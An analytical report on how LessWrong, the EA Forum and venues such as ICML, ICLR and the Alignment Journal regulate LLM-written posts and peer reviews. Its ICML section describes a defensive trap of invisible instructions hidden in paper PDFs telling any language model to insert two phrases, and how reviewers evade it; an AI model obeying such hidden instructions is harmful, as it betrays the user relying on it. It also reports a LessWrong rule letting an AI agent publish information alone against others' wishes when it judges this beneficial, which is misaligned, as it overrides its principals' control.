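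Researchers could give some participants an hour to check the argument, which would show whether people accept false claims because they lack the ability to check them or the time. If false claims became much less persuasive after an hour, specialists could protect themselves, but only on the few arguments they had time to examine. Researchers could also reveal an error afterward and see whether people's confidence returned to its original level. If it didn't, that would suggest people had forgotten why they changed their minds, as may have happened to some readers of Lawsen's joke.

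Polish and repetition add no evidence, so researchers could test whether either changes specialists' opinions even on questions nobody knows the answer to, such as whether a future system will hide its goals.

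## How should a discussion forum treat text written by a model?

LessWrong and the EA Forum both rewrote their rules on LLM text in 2026. LessWrong now requires authors to mark the passages a model wrote, while the EA Forum scans every post and labels it. Most of the evidence is moderators' explanations and users' comments, which are a better guide to what people on the forums think of the rules than to what the rules have achieved.

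### The argument from testimony

The moderator who announced LessWrong's current rule credited an essay with shaping it, TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). The essay's argument has four steps:

1. Readers care mainly about the mind that produced a text.
2. As of 2025, LLM text has no such mind behind it.
3. LLM text therefore can't play the part in communication that human text does.
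4. People therefore shouldn't share it as if someone had written it, and readers shouldn't read it that way.

TsviBT argues that the right response to a text depends on how it came about. This responds to a possible objection to the first step, that two identical texts should affect a reader in the same way. People who assert something imply that they believe it for good reasons and could explain what they mean. Readers can ask them which alternatives they rejected and where they feel least sure, and can remember how often each person turns out to be right, and on which subjects.

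Knowing who asserted what also stops a group from counting the same evidence twice. In TsviBT's example, David wants to ostracize Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on Eve, David has only one independent source. LLM text makes claims harder to trace because it combines them from many sources without naming those sources, and readers may mistake the result for a consensus.

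TsviBT also doubts that anyone has a good reason to post LLM text, arguing that people who haven't investigated a surprising claim don't know enough to post it, and people who have could write something better themselves. The second claim is too strong, because someone can understand a result thoroughly and still write badly or be working in a foreign language.

Mills (2026), in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, objects to LLM text because clear prose no longer shows that an author has thought clearly. If an author asks Claude to find holes in a muddled argument, Claude will make some up, and the author will add caveats to deal with them. The finished post has sources and caveats but no considered idea. Mills, an editor, once had Claude rewrite the abstract of an academic paper and thought the result looked good. Mills did not notice that Claude had included unnecessary details and stressed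 unimportant ones until writing a new version from scratch.

### Which version survives the replies?

Readers can check some claims without trusting the author's word. One commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined a post containing a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and another containing Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. The number would be just as valuable if a model found it, as long as anyone could check it by computer, but the accounts would be worthless if a model invented them. Most AI safety posts fall somewhere between these two. For instance, other researchers could rerun an experiment on an open model, but most readers will trust the author's word that it happened as described.

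The commenter was responding to a decision by LessWrong's moderators to promote a post that a user called Buck had generated with Claude Opus 4.1 and edited substantially. The post included remarks about Buck's teenage years online and about the opinions of people Buck knew, which would have misled readers if Claude had made them up. Buck then published the original draft, which contained both passages word for word. Readers could confirm that the remarks were genuine only because Buck had kept the draft.

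Much real use is collaborative in this way. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), a reply to Mills written jointly with Claude, accepts that the failures Mills describes are real but defends writing with a model. TsviBT would rather see the prompt than the output, but a commenter pointed out that nobody could recreate the result of a long exchange from a prompt alone. TsviBT also concedes that the objection to model-written text weakens as the person changes more of it.

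The comparison to ghostwriting is harder for critics of LLM text to answer. On the EA Forum, Dawn Drescher noted that busy senior researchers sometimes talk through an idea and have a junior colleague write the article, and saw no reason to treat a model differently. Another user, Nick Laing, thinks human ghostwriting is wrong too. A commenter on TsviBT's essay agreed that much the same objection applies to human ghostwriters, but thought they had never caused a problem because they cost so much more than a model. That seems right, and it makes ghostwriting a poor precedent for a forum that receives several model-written posts a day.

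The second step of the argument is the easiest to challenge. Commenters pointed out that models already checked and corrected their own work in 2025. TsviBT replied that they lacked the deeper processes that create new concepts, a claim that is harder to defend now that models do original research. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this step. As another commenter put it, LLM text isn't the poster's testimony even if the model has a mind. LessWrong's announcement likewise treats the fact that someone else produced the text as enough. It compares this to plagiarism, which misinforms readers about what the author believes.

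The objection to model-written text that holds up is about accountability. People who post under their own names lead readers to think that they hold the views in the post and can defend them. If they can't, the post is misleading, whether a model or a ghostwriter wrote it. This objection doesn't apply to a checked proof, or to an author who stands behind every claim, however much help the author had. Its weakness is that authors have to judge for themselves whether they stand behind a text. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, writers mostly approved paragraphs that made them seem surer than they were, so an honest author can vouch for a text and be wrong about what it conveys.

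Mills's argument also holds up, but as practical advice about readers' time. One commenter objected that it relies on confirmation bias, because readers notice bad LLM text but never find out when good text they took for human writing came from an LLM. The commenter asked for blind tests, comparing these readers to music fans who were certain they could tell MP3s from uncompressed files. Mills replied that some people may well use models skillfully, but those who use them badly don't know it. Mills would therefore give everyone the same advice, much as one might warn the public against cave diving and let the experts ignore the warning.

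### LessWrong's first rule and its replacement

Gwern suggested in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* that people should have to improve LLM text before posting it on LessWrong, unless they were presenting it as a sample of model output. The site's first rule on LLM text, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, took a similar approach in March 2025. Authors had to add significant value to the model's output and vouch for all of it. The guideline was to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. Authors were not to include anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, or to write in the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later barred first-time writers from using any LLM text.

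The 2025 rule also covered AI agents, which normally needed a human collaborator to vouch for the post. An agent could post alone if it had little-known information and a well-considered belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. This applied even if someone wanted the information kept secret. LessWrong kept this provision when it replaced the rest of the rule.

A year later the moderators concluded that banning the AI-assistant style had in effect banned LLM writing. They had also enforced the ban unevenly, because they review a newcomer's first posts but let approved users post without review. Established users could therefore often break a rule that kept newcomers out.

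The March 2026 rule defines "LLM output" and requires authors to put it in a content block, a marked part of the post that shows the model's name.

| Counts as LLM output | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote alone | Text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited | Text that a person wrote using facts or arguments found with a model's help |
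| Text that a model wrote and a person edited | Computer code |

The site's detector ignores the blocks. If the rest of a post scores too high, the site now rejects it automatically, even if the author is an approved user. The moderators also planned to lower the threshold. The new rule is more permissive in that established users can publish as much LLM text as they like inside blocks, but it is stricter for users who had been mixing a model's sentences with their own without disclosing it. Newcomers gained little, since the moderators warned that they would probably reject a first post consisting mostly of blocks.

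### Objections to the 2026 rule

Neel Nanda, whose dictated posts had scored zero on the detector, complained that the rule required the same format for every kind of assistance, and that he read this format as "this is LLM slop which you should ignore". Taken literally, the rule would have required him to mark several of his most popular posts, and he said he would have broken it or published elsewhere. He proposed that authors either choose a tag showing how much a model had contributed or declare that they stood by a post as much as if they had written every word.

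A moderator answered that LessWrong posts often give testimony about inner experiences, such as finding a result surprising, and that a "50% AI written" tag wouldn't tell readers which of these the author had really had. The moderator said that Nanda's declaration was roughly the right standard but that authors couldn't be trusted to apply it. Many newcomers already attached such declarations to slop, and even highly rated users misjudged their own posts too often. The moderators offered to check heavily edited posts in advance and exempt the ones that passed.

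The moderators gave different reasons for accepting Nanda's existing posts. The one who replied about testimony treated transcription as a separate use that the rule didn't address. Another said the result was acceptable if Nanda would never have to disown a sentence when someone asked why he was so confident in it. That condition is sensible, but it isn't part of the definition. In practice, an author can leave text outside a block if it passes the detector and doesn't seem machine-written to a moderator. These checks measure style, so they favor people who can make a model sound human, whether or not they believe what they post.

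The rule also doesn't cover facts and arguments that came from a model, so an author can restate a model's mistake in their own words without breaking it. Moderators on the site once promoted a post about solar storms whose author had used LLMs in the research. A user then showed it to an expert, who judged its plasma physics "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the choice conceded that the post contained more errors than he would have wanted, but still thought its main thesis held up and that complaints about LLM use missed the point. The case doesn't prove that a model was to blame, since people made serious mistakes before they had LLMs. One commenter suggested a better test for such posts, which was whether the author could defend each claim without consulting a model.

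Other users feared that the rule restricted their vocabulary too much. It counts text as LLM output if the author "borrows language" from a model, and one user thought this would make it impossible to discuss a topic with a chatbot before writing about it. A moderator explained that "borrows language" referred to whole phrases, such as the headings that chatbots often use, and did not cover single terms or useful concepts.

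Forum members also disagreed about how the blocks should look. Text inside them appears in a slightly different font, and several readers missed a block or couldn't see where it ended. The designer had made the blocks subtle because an obtrusive warning would discourage authors from using them. Another moderator wanted them to look like quotations, and thought it was a mistake for more than three-quarters of users to rely heavily on LLMs for writing. The label needs to be visible enough for readers to notice without driving them away, since authors would then avoid using it. One commenter liked the subtle design because authors would use the blocks freely, which would help him decide whom to ignore.

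### Should automated research carry a label?

Alignment researchers are especially affected by this question because models increasingly do their experiments as well as their writing. Shortly before the 2026 rule took effect, a LessWrong user argued that it would push automated alignment research to other sites. Researchers would have to produce good work and then persuade people to read it despite the label, and the user thought only the first should matter. The user saw little reason to spend weeks guiding Claude Code through a project if the result would be treated like careless slop. The user also thought that the people best at directing AI research might not be the ones with established reputations.

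The moderator replied that LessWrong had only ever prohibited unmarked writing by models, not research by them. If a result was good, a human expert could verify it and either write it up or vouch for it, with little work compared to producing it. The moderator also believed that current models couldn't yet do alignment research on their own at an acceptable cost. When they could, the first results would most likely come from AI companies, and the site would have to rethink much more than how it labels text written by models.

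The user answered that new tools spread unevenly and that academics, not companies, were publicizing automated papers. The user suggested that people could give up some karma, the site's points for well-received posts, to have careful LLM-assisted work kept apart from the rest, and that anyone who abused this trust would lose it.

*Florian Dietz's Shortform* describes a case that fits the moderator's account. Dietz had an idea for an experiment on what he called deliberate epistemic uncertainty. Claude Code simplified it into a two-factor design and did most of the work, while Dietz set the direction and reviewed the results critically. He disclosed this division of labor on LessWrong. So the site hosts research done mostly by a model, at least when a person takes responsibility for it.

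The moderator's answer works as long as people remain closely involved. Researchers who have reviewed an experiment can easily write a few paragraphs about what they checked, and readers need that information anyway. But the judgment about models' abilities dates from early 2026 and is already becoming outdated. If one person can supervise dozens of projects, writing each one up by hand would slow publication. The current rule allows a reasonable compromise in which the supervisor writes a short account of what they verified and puts the model's full report in a block. This helps unknown researchers less, because a first post that is mostly blocks will probably be rejected.

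### The EA Forum's change of course

The EA Forum began with a much looser rule. Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum* tentatively allowed AI-generated content, required bots to have "(bot)" in their names, and let people publish posts composed with AI help under their own names. In February 2026, Fairless's *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* called for strong disclosure norms on the forum and in organizations, and opened by disclosing that Claude and Grammarly had lightly copyedited the post.

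Starting May 7, 2026, the EA Forum required authors who had a model write or redraft text to say so at the top of the post. Using a model for research or feedback needed no disclosure. Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, rejected a ban because some writers find LLMs very helpful and some readers don't mind the result. They also rejected relying on votes alone, because readers would waste time on posts that looked good but had little substance.

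Some users disliked having to read a disclaimer before the first sentence. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who suggested color codes, also thought that putting disclosure at the top implied that a post was somewhat bad. Authors might then choose methods that required no disclosure, even if they produced a worse post. Tremlett admitted that part of the purpose was to make AI drafting slightly less attractive, but expected that this would rarely make posts worse.

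Commenters on *EA Forum LLM-use policy* also disagreed about whether readers have a right to know that a model was used. One user compared disclosure to the ingredient list on a food packet. Another replied that people can't see what is in their food but can see every word of a post and judge it directly, and suggested that compulsory disclosure might be an inappropriate form of thought policing. This is a good reply if readers only want to judge the argument, but not if they want to know what the author believes, which they can't learn from the text alone.

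The disclosure policy lasted eight weeks. By July 3, Tremlett and Francis had seen people add unnecessary disclosures when they had used no AI or had used it only for research. Others posted low-effort AI text beneath a statement that they had substantially edited and endorsed it, and some of these statements were false. This also counts against Nanda's proposal for LessWrong, because a declaration that takes no effort to make can't distinguish him from someone who hasn't read their own post.

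The forum now runs Pangram on each post and assigns it one of four bands: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Comments and quick takes (short informal posts) aren't labeled, though the moderators would still appreciate disclosure there. Authors can see the label while a post is a draft and can contact the moderators to dispute it.

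### How the two approaches differ

| | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| What gets the label | Separate passages | The whole post |
| Who applies it | The author | Pangram |
| Who handles difficult cases | Moderators, who can grant an exemption in advance | Moderators, who hear disputes |
| What happens to LLM text the author hasn't marked | Automatic rejection above a threshold | Publication with a label |
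| What else can happen | Newcomers' posts made up mostly of blocks rarely get approval | Moderators move low-quality posts off the front page |

A detector's mistake harms an author more on LessWrong, where it can block a post, than on the EA Forum, where it may put off some readers. Detectors are least accurate on human text that a model has polished, so LessWrong's lower threshold puts careful authors who use a model for editing at some risk. The EA Forum's moderators found Pangram "remarkably accurate" while the disclosure rule was in force, but they didn't explain how they determined who wrote the disputed posts.

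LessWrong's labels are more informative than the EA Forum's when authors use them honestly, because readers can see which claims a model worded. But several users said that good collaborative writing doesn't divide neatly into human and machine passages. The EA Forum's labels avoid this problem by describing the whole post, and they don't depend on anyone's honesty, but they give less detail. A post labeled "Mostly AI-written" might be a cleaned-up dictation or an essay that its author barely read, and only the dictation is close to testimony.

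For debates about AI safety, the EA Forum's system seems the better default because wrongly labeling a post does less harm than wrongly rejecting it. The system would be more useful if people who publish labeled posts also listed the main claims they had checked and how they had checked them. Such a list would be harder to fake than a general endorsement because readers could ask about the details.

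### Has either rule improved discussion?

Neither forum appears to have published any measurement showing that its rule improved discussion. The best evidence is the EA Forum moderators' own account that their disclosure rule failed. Nick Laing wrote in May that the forum didn't seem to have a big slop problem, possibly because of moderation, but he couldn't know what would have happened without it. On LessWrong, *A Letter to the Editor* expresses surprise at how many rejected posts the moderators had identified as LLM text, and supports the principle while raising concerns about borderline cases. Comments like these can reveal problems with a rule, but they can't show whether it improved debate.

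The EA Forum could test whether its labels help or prejudice readers by hiding them from a random half of readers for a few months. If readers who saw the labels skipped weak posts and spent the time on better ones, the labels would be helping. If they also abandoned posts that other readers found valuable, the labels would be prejudicing them. Comparing posts just above and just below the cutoff for a label would be easier but less reliable, because authors can check their label in advance and edit until it disappears.

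Either forum could test the testimony argument. Moderators would pick a random claim from each post in a sample and, a week after publication, call the author briefly to ask whether they still endorsed it and why. A call would work better than an email because the author could use a model to answer an email. Suppose that 30% of authors with heavily AI-written posts couldn't defend the claim, compared with 10% of other authors. With about 60 posts in each group, a forum would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If there were no difference, the case for labels would have to rest on the quality of the posts and the time readers spend on them.

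LessWrong also needs to know what its detector rejects. The user who defended automated research thought it would be worth letting some LLM posts through for what the site might learn. It would be less disruptive to give specialists a random sample of automatically rejected posts, mixed with accepted posts by authors of similar standing, and ask them to list any ideas that were both new and sound. The specialists would recognize some of the LLM prose, so an assistant should first reduce every post to a plain list of its claims.

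## What rules have conferences and journals tried, and have they worked?

Authors can't ignore a weak review the way readers can ignore a weak forum post, because the review helps decide whether their paper gets accepted. Conferences and journals have therefore gone further than the forums in punishing people who misuse language models, and many of their rules apply to reviewers. Nearly all the evidence on whether such rules work comes from two machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR. The Alignment Journal has a very different policy for AI safety papers, but it opened too recently to have results.

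### Four approaches

The simplest rule is a ban. BJPS (2026), a philosophy of science journal, forbids referees to use AI in formulating a report. Its editors think an overly strict rule is less risky than an overly lenient one, and they regard philosophy as something people do for other people. They also forbid referees and editors to show a submitted manuscript to any AI system, including the detector Pangram. This protects authors' confidentiality but prevents the editors from using Pangram to check whether a model wrote the manuscript.

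Other publishers permit a few uses. Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the language and structure of a report they wrote themselves, but they may not show it the manuscript (Panda, 2026, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*). A model that hasn't seen a paper can't easily supply criticisms of it, so this rule also helps keep reviews independent. It would help less in machine learning, where a model can often find the paper online as a preprint.

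A third group relies on disclosure. Reiter and Berinsky (2025) reported in *AJPS AI Policy* that political science editors were inclined to require disclosure because they could not reliably detect AI use. AJPS, which Reiter and Berinsky edit, now treats undisclosed AI use as grounds for declining a paper, although such use is still hard to prove.

PREreview, a site where people publish reviews of preprints, has a gentler policy, dated October 2026, that aims to make AI use clear without punishing anyone. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, describes reviews that seemed AI-written but carried no declaration, and reviewers who declared their AI use properly but published many reviews very quickly. The policy may produce more honest declarations, but it does nothing about reviewers who already declared their AI use and published too many reviews.

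The Alignment Journal lets reviewers use AI however they like, and tries to make careful reviewing worth their while with money and public credit.

| Approach | What it assumes about enforcement | What it assumes about reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Organizers can catch enough violators, or reviewers will obey anyway | Some would hand over their judgment if they were allowed to use a model |
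| Limited permission | Reviewers will respect a limit that nobody else can observe | They are honest but need help with reading or writing |
| Disclosure with responsibility | Organizers can punish bad content without proving who wrote it | They will admit to using AI if the admission costs them little |
| Open use with changed incentives | Editors can tell good reviews from bad ones | They respond to money and reputation |

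### ICML's two policies

ICML tried prohibition and limited permission side by side in 2026. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report that the past reviewers they surveyed were split. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited permission. As authors, about half would have required the ban. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted about these options replied, so the percentages are rough. About 40% also said that losing LLM help with their writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing, which would have been a serious problem for ICML when submissions were doubling.

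The chairs for position papers, which argue for a view, took part in the first discussions. Everyone there agreed that reviewers should not use models to evaluate papers or write reviews, but they were open to reviewers using models to understand a paper or polish their text.

ICML let authors require the ban but hid their choice from the paper's reviewers, so the reviewers couldn't hold it against them. For each submission, the authors had to nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal reviewer" of other papers. Anyone whose own paper required the ban had to be willing to follow it when reviewing. ICML imposed the ban only on reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine. The chairs expected these reviewers to be more cooperative than people under a universal ban.

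Under the permissive policy, ICML suggested that reviewers first ask a model about difficult concepts and related work, then write down the paper's strengths and weaknesses and their overall judgment without it. They could then use the model again to polish the review. This order would keep the criticisms independent, but only if reviewers followed it. The chairs admitted that they couldn't realistically enforce parts of the policy, such as the rule that reviewers use only services that don't train on the papers. They also knew that they couldn't use some detectors if reviewers were allowed to polish their reviews with a model.

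### The hidden phrases

To catch reviewers who broke the ban, ICML hid instructions in the papers themselves. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe the method:

1. The organizers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random and added an instruction to the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. A person reading the PDF would not see the instruction.
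3. They looked for the two phrases in the reviews of that paper.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden instruction.

The list allows more than 14 billion pairs of phrases, so a reviewer is extremely unlikely to use the right pair by accident. The organizers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of all the reviews under the ban at one in 10,000, whereas Pangram's one in 10,000 is the chance of wrongly flagging each human-written text.

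The first version of the organizers' post, by Agarwal and colleagues, mistakenly linked the 497 rejected papers to all 506 flagged reviewers. A correction on March 26 linked them to only 398 of those reviewers.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 795 | Flagged reviews by people under the ban, about 1% of all ICML reviews |
| 506 | Reviewers who wrote those reviews |
| 398 | Flagged reviewers who were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration |
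| 497 | Papers that ICML rejected because one of those 398 was the reciprocal reviewer |
| 108 | Flagged reviewers who were not reciprocal reviewers for any active paper |
| 51 | Flagged reviewers with matches in more than half of their reviews |

ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also removed the 51 repeat offenders from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews, including those that weren't flagged.

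The method mainly catches reviewers who give a model the PDF and paste its answer into the review form. It misses anyone who removes the hidden text, rewrites the answer or only asks the model questions. Some models also ignore the hidden instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline. The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, so careful reviewers could avoid being caught.

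ICML's detection method probably missed most violations. If a third of all reviews fell under the ban, ICML flagged about 3% of those. But in ICML's accompanying anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM. Many of them may have asked a model to explain part of the paper or improve a few sentences, which the method would usually not detect. A match proves that a reviewer used a model, but not that the model supplied the judgment. Agarwal and colleagues made no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

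### Was ICML's punishment fair?

The evidence against the flagged reviewers was very strong, and they had agreed to the rule. The punishment is harder to defend because it also fell on their co-authors, who lost a paper over a review they might never have seen. Co-authors have some say in who becomes the reciprocal reviewer, so the threat might encourage them to choose someone reliable. ICML could have punished only the offenders by barring them from submitting the following year, but a student whose name is on one rejected paper would still prefer such a ban to losing the paper.

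The penalties also hurt other authors. Area chairs had to find new reviewers for papers that had lost a review, and ICML warned that some of the reviewers it had punished might stop responding about the papers they were still reviewing.

ICML also took action only against reviewers under the ban. The permissive policy still forbade having a model write the whole review, and the hidden phrases were in every PDF, but finding them in a review didn't prove that a reviewer had broken this rule. They could also appear when a model polished a human-written review with the paper attached, which was allowed. A reviewer under the permissive policy could therefore have a model write everything without being caught by this method, while a reviewer under the ban could lose a paper for much lighter use.

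It is not known whether the penalties deterred anyone. Information about the trap was public, but it did not deter at least 506 people, many of whom may never have heard of it. ICML announced the rejections after these reviews were in, so any effect of the punishment will appear only at later conferences. People who would otherwise have broken the rule may obey it, or they may learn to strip hidden text from a PDF. Either would reduce the number of matches, so counting matches in later years won't show which happened.

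### ICLR's rules on disclosure and false claims

ICLR 2026 allowed authors and reviewers to use LLMs but required them to disclose any use and take responsibility for the output. It also prohibited them from making false or misleading claims, fabricating data or misrepresenting results, whether or not they used a model.

In November 2025, after complaints about generated papers and poor reviews, ICLR said it would reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews containing false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. Authors who received such a review could report it confidentially. The organizers would use detectors only to decide where to look, and would reject a paper only if an area chair or a more senior chair found concrete evidence of a problem.

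ICLR later said it had run two detectors on all of its more than 75,000 reviews and emailed area chairs about those that both flagged as entirely LLM-generated. The area chairs were to treat a flag as one sign of a low-quality review, much as they would treat extreme shortness. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers whose judgments were sound and who had used a model only to help with the writing. Reviewers who repeatedly submitted low-quality reviews would be excluded from future reviewer pools.

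Using two detectors reduces false alarms only if they make different mistakes. In the test by Saha and colleagues, Pangram and GPTZero each labeled about 3% of polished human reviews as AI-written. If those errors were unrelated, both would mislabel the same review only about 0.1% of the time. If the same polished style caused both detectors' errors, the second detector would hardly help. ICLR's more important safeguard was that an area chair read the review before deciding what to do.

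The organizers found a clearer sign of carelessness in the papers themselves, many of which cited works that don't exist. They dealt with these in three steps:

1. Software extracted each paper's references and looked for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web.
2. Area chairs checked the references it couldn't find. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a title into English.
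3. The program chairs checked every flagged reference again, and rejected papers with confirmed inventions. Authors could appeal.

At least three people examined each flagged paper. An invented reference is good evidence of carelessness because anyone can look for the cited work. A person who invents one without a model deserves the same penalty. But the check doesn't catch other carelessness, such as citing real works that don't support a paper's claims, and models that search before they write will probably invent fewer references.

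ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions without judging their merits, partly because of invented references. The organizers had promised to report openly on rejected papers and irresponsible reviewers, but their retrospective doesn't separate rejections for invented references from those for other violations, or give the number of reviewers they penalized. Readers therefore can't tell how often the organizers carried out the threats in the November announcement.

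There is also no good comparison of review quality before and after the rules. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a security flaw and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. After reports of threats and collusion, ICLR restored the scores from before the rebuttals, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs, which makes 2026 a poor year for comparison. The detector MELD flagged a larger share of ICLR's reviews the following year, so the crackdown evidently didn't reduce LLM use, but ICLR mainly wanted to reduce bad reviews.

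### The Alignment Journal's plan

The Alignment Journal's organizers think banning reviewers from using LLMs would be unenforceable and unwise. They consider it as futile as telling reviewers not to be lazy. They want reviewers to use models for whatever models do well, which they expect to include more tasks over time. They also expect that looking for LLMs' stylistic habits will soon stop working as a way to catch lazy reviewers.

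In its first announcement, the Alignment Journal described peer review as a public good that is in short supply because individual reviewers have poor incentives. Its response was a tentative policy that allows everyone to use AI, holds everyone responsible for the claims they make, and requires reviewers to tick a box if they used AI. Repeating a model's error would be as serious as repeating something false that a colleague had mentioned in passing. Everyone in the review discussion would see whether the box was ticked, because expectations about AI use are still changing.

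The Alignment Journal gave an example of how it might pay reviewers. They would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline. They would also get $300 for writing a public "reviewer abstract" covering the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats, and who should read it. If the journal accepted the paper, it would normally publish the reviewers' names, and they could sign the abstract.

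These payments could encourage quick, mediocre reviews. For a 20-page paper, an adequate review in the first week would earn $800, while an excellent one that took all four weeks would earn $1,000. A reviewer who had a model write something passable on the first day would make almost as much as one who spent weeks checking a proof. The plan therefore depends on editors noticing poor work and refusing to pay in full for it. The organizers expect to adjust the payments, or drop them if they backfire.

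The organizers of a conference called ODYSSEY tried paying reviewers about $850 per paper for its proceedings. The first reports came promptly, but the reviewers' later replies were slow, and the organizers couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadline. They note that some people can't accept payment, including most reviewers who work for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

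Public credit would not improve reviews of rejected papers, because the journal planned to keep those reviewers anonymous, so a careless review would do little harm to their reputations. Authors could publish the discussion if they thought it unfair, but the organizers acknowledge that reviewers could still block good papers unjustly without being identified.

The Alignment Journal also planned to buy an AI report on each paper from a specialized service, for about $30, and to show it to reviewers only after they had filed their own first report. Otherwise, reviewers might start from the AI report's criticisms and not look far beyond them. Reviewers already wait to see one another's reports for the same reason. But they could still consult their own chatbots before filing, so the delay would prevent only the journal's AI report from influencing their first report.

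Editors would also use AI detectors, but only to flag submissions for a closer look, because obviously machine-written text still tends to be poor. They would reject some easily generated kinds of writing without review. The Alignment Journal's announced scope excludes surveys without deep synthesis and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, whoever wrote them.

### What the journal kept

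The journal opened to all submissions in October 2026. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, still listed paid and attributed reviews, published review summaries and an LLM-assisted workflow as its main innovations. According to its homepage, the journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and will publish a review summary with every paper. "Review summary" seems to be the new name for the reviewer abstract.

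The Alignment Journal's homepage didn't mention rules on AI use, so it's unclear whether the journal kept the disclosure box and the delayed AI report. The homepage listed four papers under review, none of which yet had its full number of reviewers, as expected for a journal that has just opened. Nobody can yet say, then, whether the payments improve reviews.

Even if they do, large conferences couldn't easily copy them. The organizers consider about $3,000 per paper a reasonable amount to spend on reviewers. At that price, reviewing ICML's 24,661 submissions would have cost about $74 million.

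### Honesty and independent criticism

People have a reason to hide their use of AI if penalties are harsh or if readers hold disclosure against them. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026) argues that most policies tell authors what to disclose but not how reviewers should interpret it. Reviewers know roughly how to treat a declared conflict of interest, but one reviewer may read "I used Claude" as good practice and another as an admission of wrongdoing. Authors who disclose honestly therefore take a risk they could avoid by hiding their use of AI. The Alignment Journal's disclosure box could create the same problem for reviewers, since the editors who see it may also decide whether a review was excellent. The journal could reduce the risk by promising to judge reviews only on their content.

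Reviewers who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated, because they can't assume that the authors chose the claims and can defend them. They hope this will push conferences and journals to find better ways to assure reviewers of that, but they don't want anyone to reject a paper just because its prose looks AI-generated. The commitment gives authors a reason to write their own papers, but also to disguise a model's prose. If the reviewers who sign it are unusually conscientious, the papers they decline may go to less careful ones.

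For AI safety papers, the best of these rules is probably ICLR's, which punishes false claims and invented references, whoever or whatever produced them. Hidden phrases are a useful addition where a venue has promised authors a review without LLMs, if the penalty falls on the reviewer. Neither does much to keep criticisms independent, because a reviewer can take three accurate objections from a chatbot, reword them and pass every check that ICML and ICLR used.

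A ban would solve this if reviewers obeyed it, but many don't. A simple disclosure box doesn't solve it either, because an area chair who sees two ticked boxes can't tell whether the reviewers used a model to fix their grammar or got the same objection from the same model. PREreview uses a better form of disclosure. Its "AI-Supported Review" label is meant to show readers that a reviewer used a model to come up with ideas for the feedback, and an optional text box lets the reviewer describe how (Sansing, 2026, *PREreview platform news, 30 October 2026*).

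A conference could ask reviewers to mark each criticism that a model suggested first. Some would lie, but the honest answers would help an area chair decide whether to count three matching complaints as three independent opinions. Reviewers would have less reason to lie than under a ban, because a marked criticism could still be correct and useful to the authors.

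## Can language models improve criticism and debate?

The best evidence that language models can improve criticism comes from conferences that have built a model into peer review under their own rules. When people consult a model on their own initiative, by contrast, nobody controls what it sees, when they read its answer or how much of it they copy. Other favorable evidence comes from scientists' assessments of reviews of natural-science papers and from political discussions among British adults, but none of the favorable evidence comes from AI safety venues.

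### Private advice to reviewers

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report a randomized experiment at ICLR 2025. They randomly picked about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive advice from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, the system compared it with the paper and looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then sent the reviewer private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. The researchers designed the system to improve a review's existing points, not to add new ones. Only 18,946 reviews received advice, because some needed none and some of the advice failed automatic checks.

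Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received advice, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The advice therefore seems to have prompted about 3,200 revisions. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3, a question the paper did not already answer.

Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That figure doesn't describe the average revision, because the 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. Most reviewers who received suggestions revised nothing. Those who did revise also added 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which length biased people's judgments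 of reviews.

Authors wrote 6% longer rebuttals when the reviewer had been selected to receive advice, and reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. Authors and reviewers may have been discussing the paper more seriously, or they may just have had more to read. The acceptance rate didn't change significantly.

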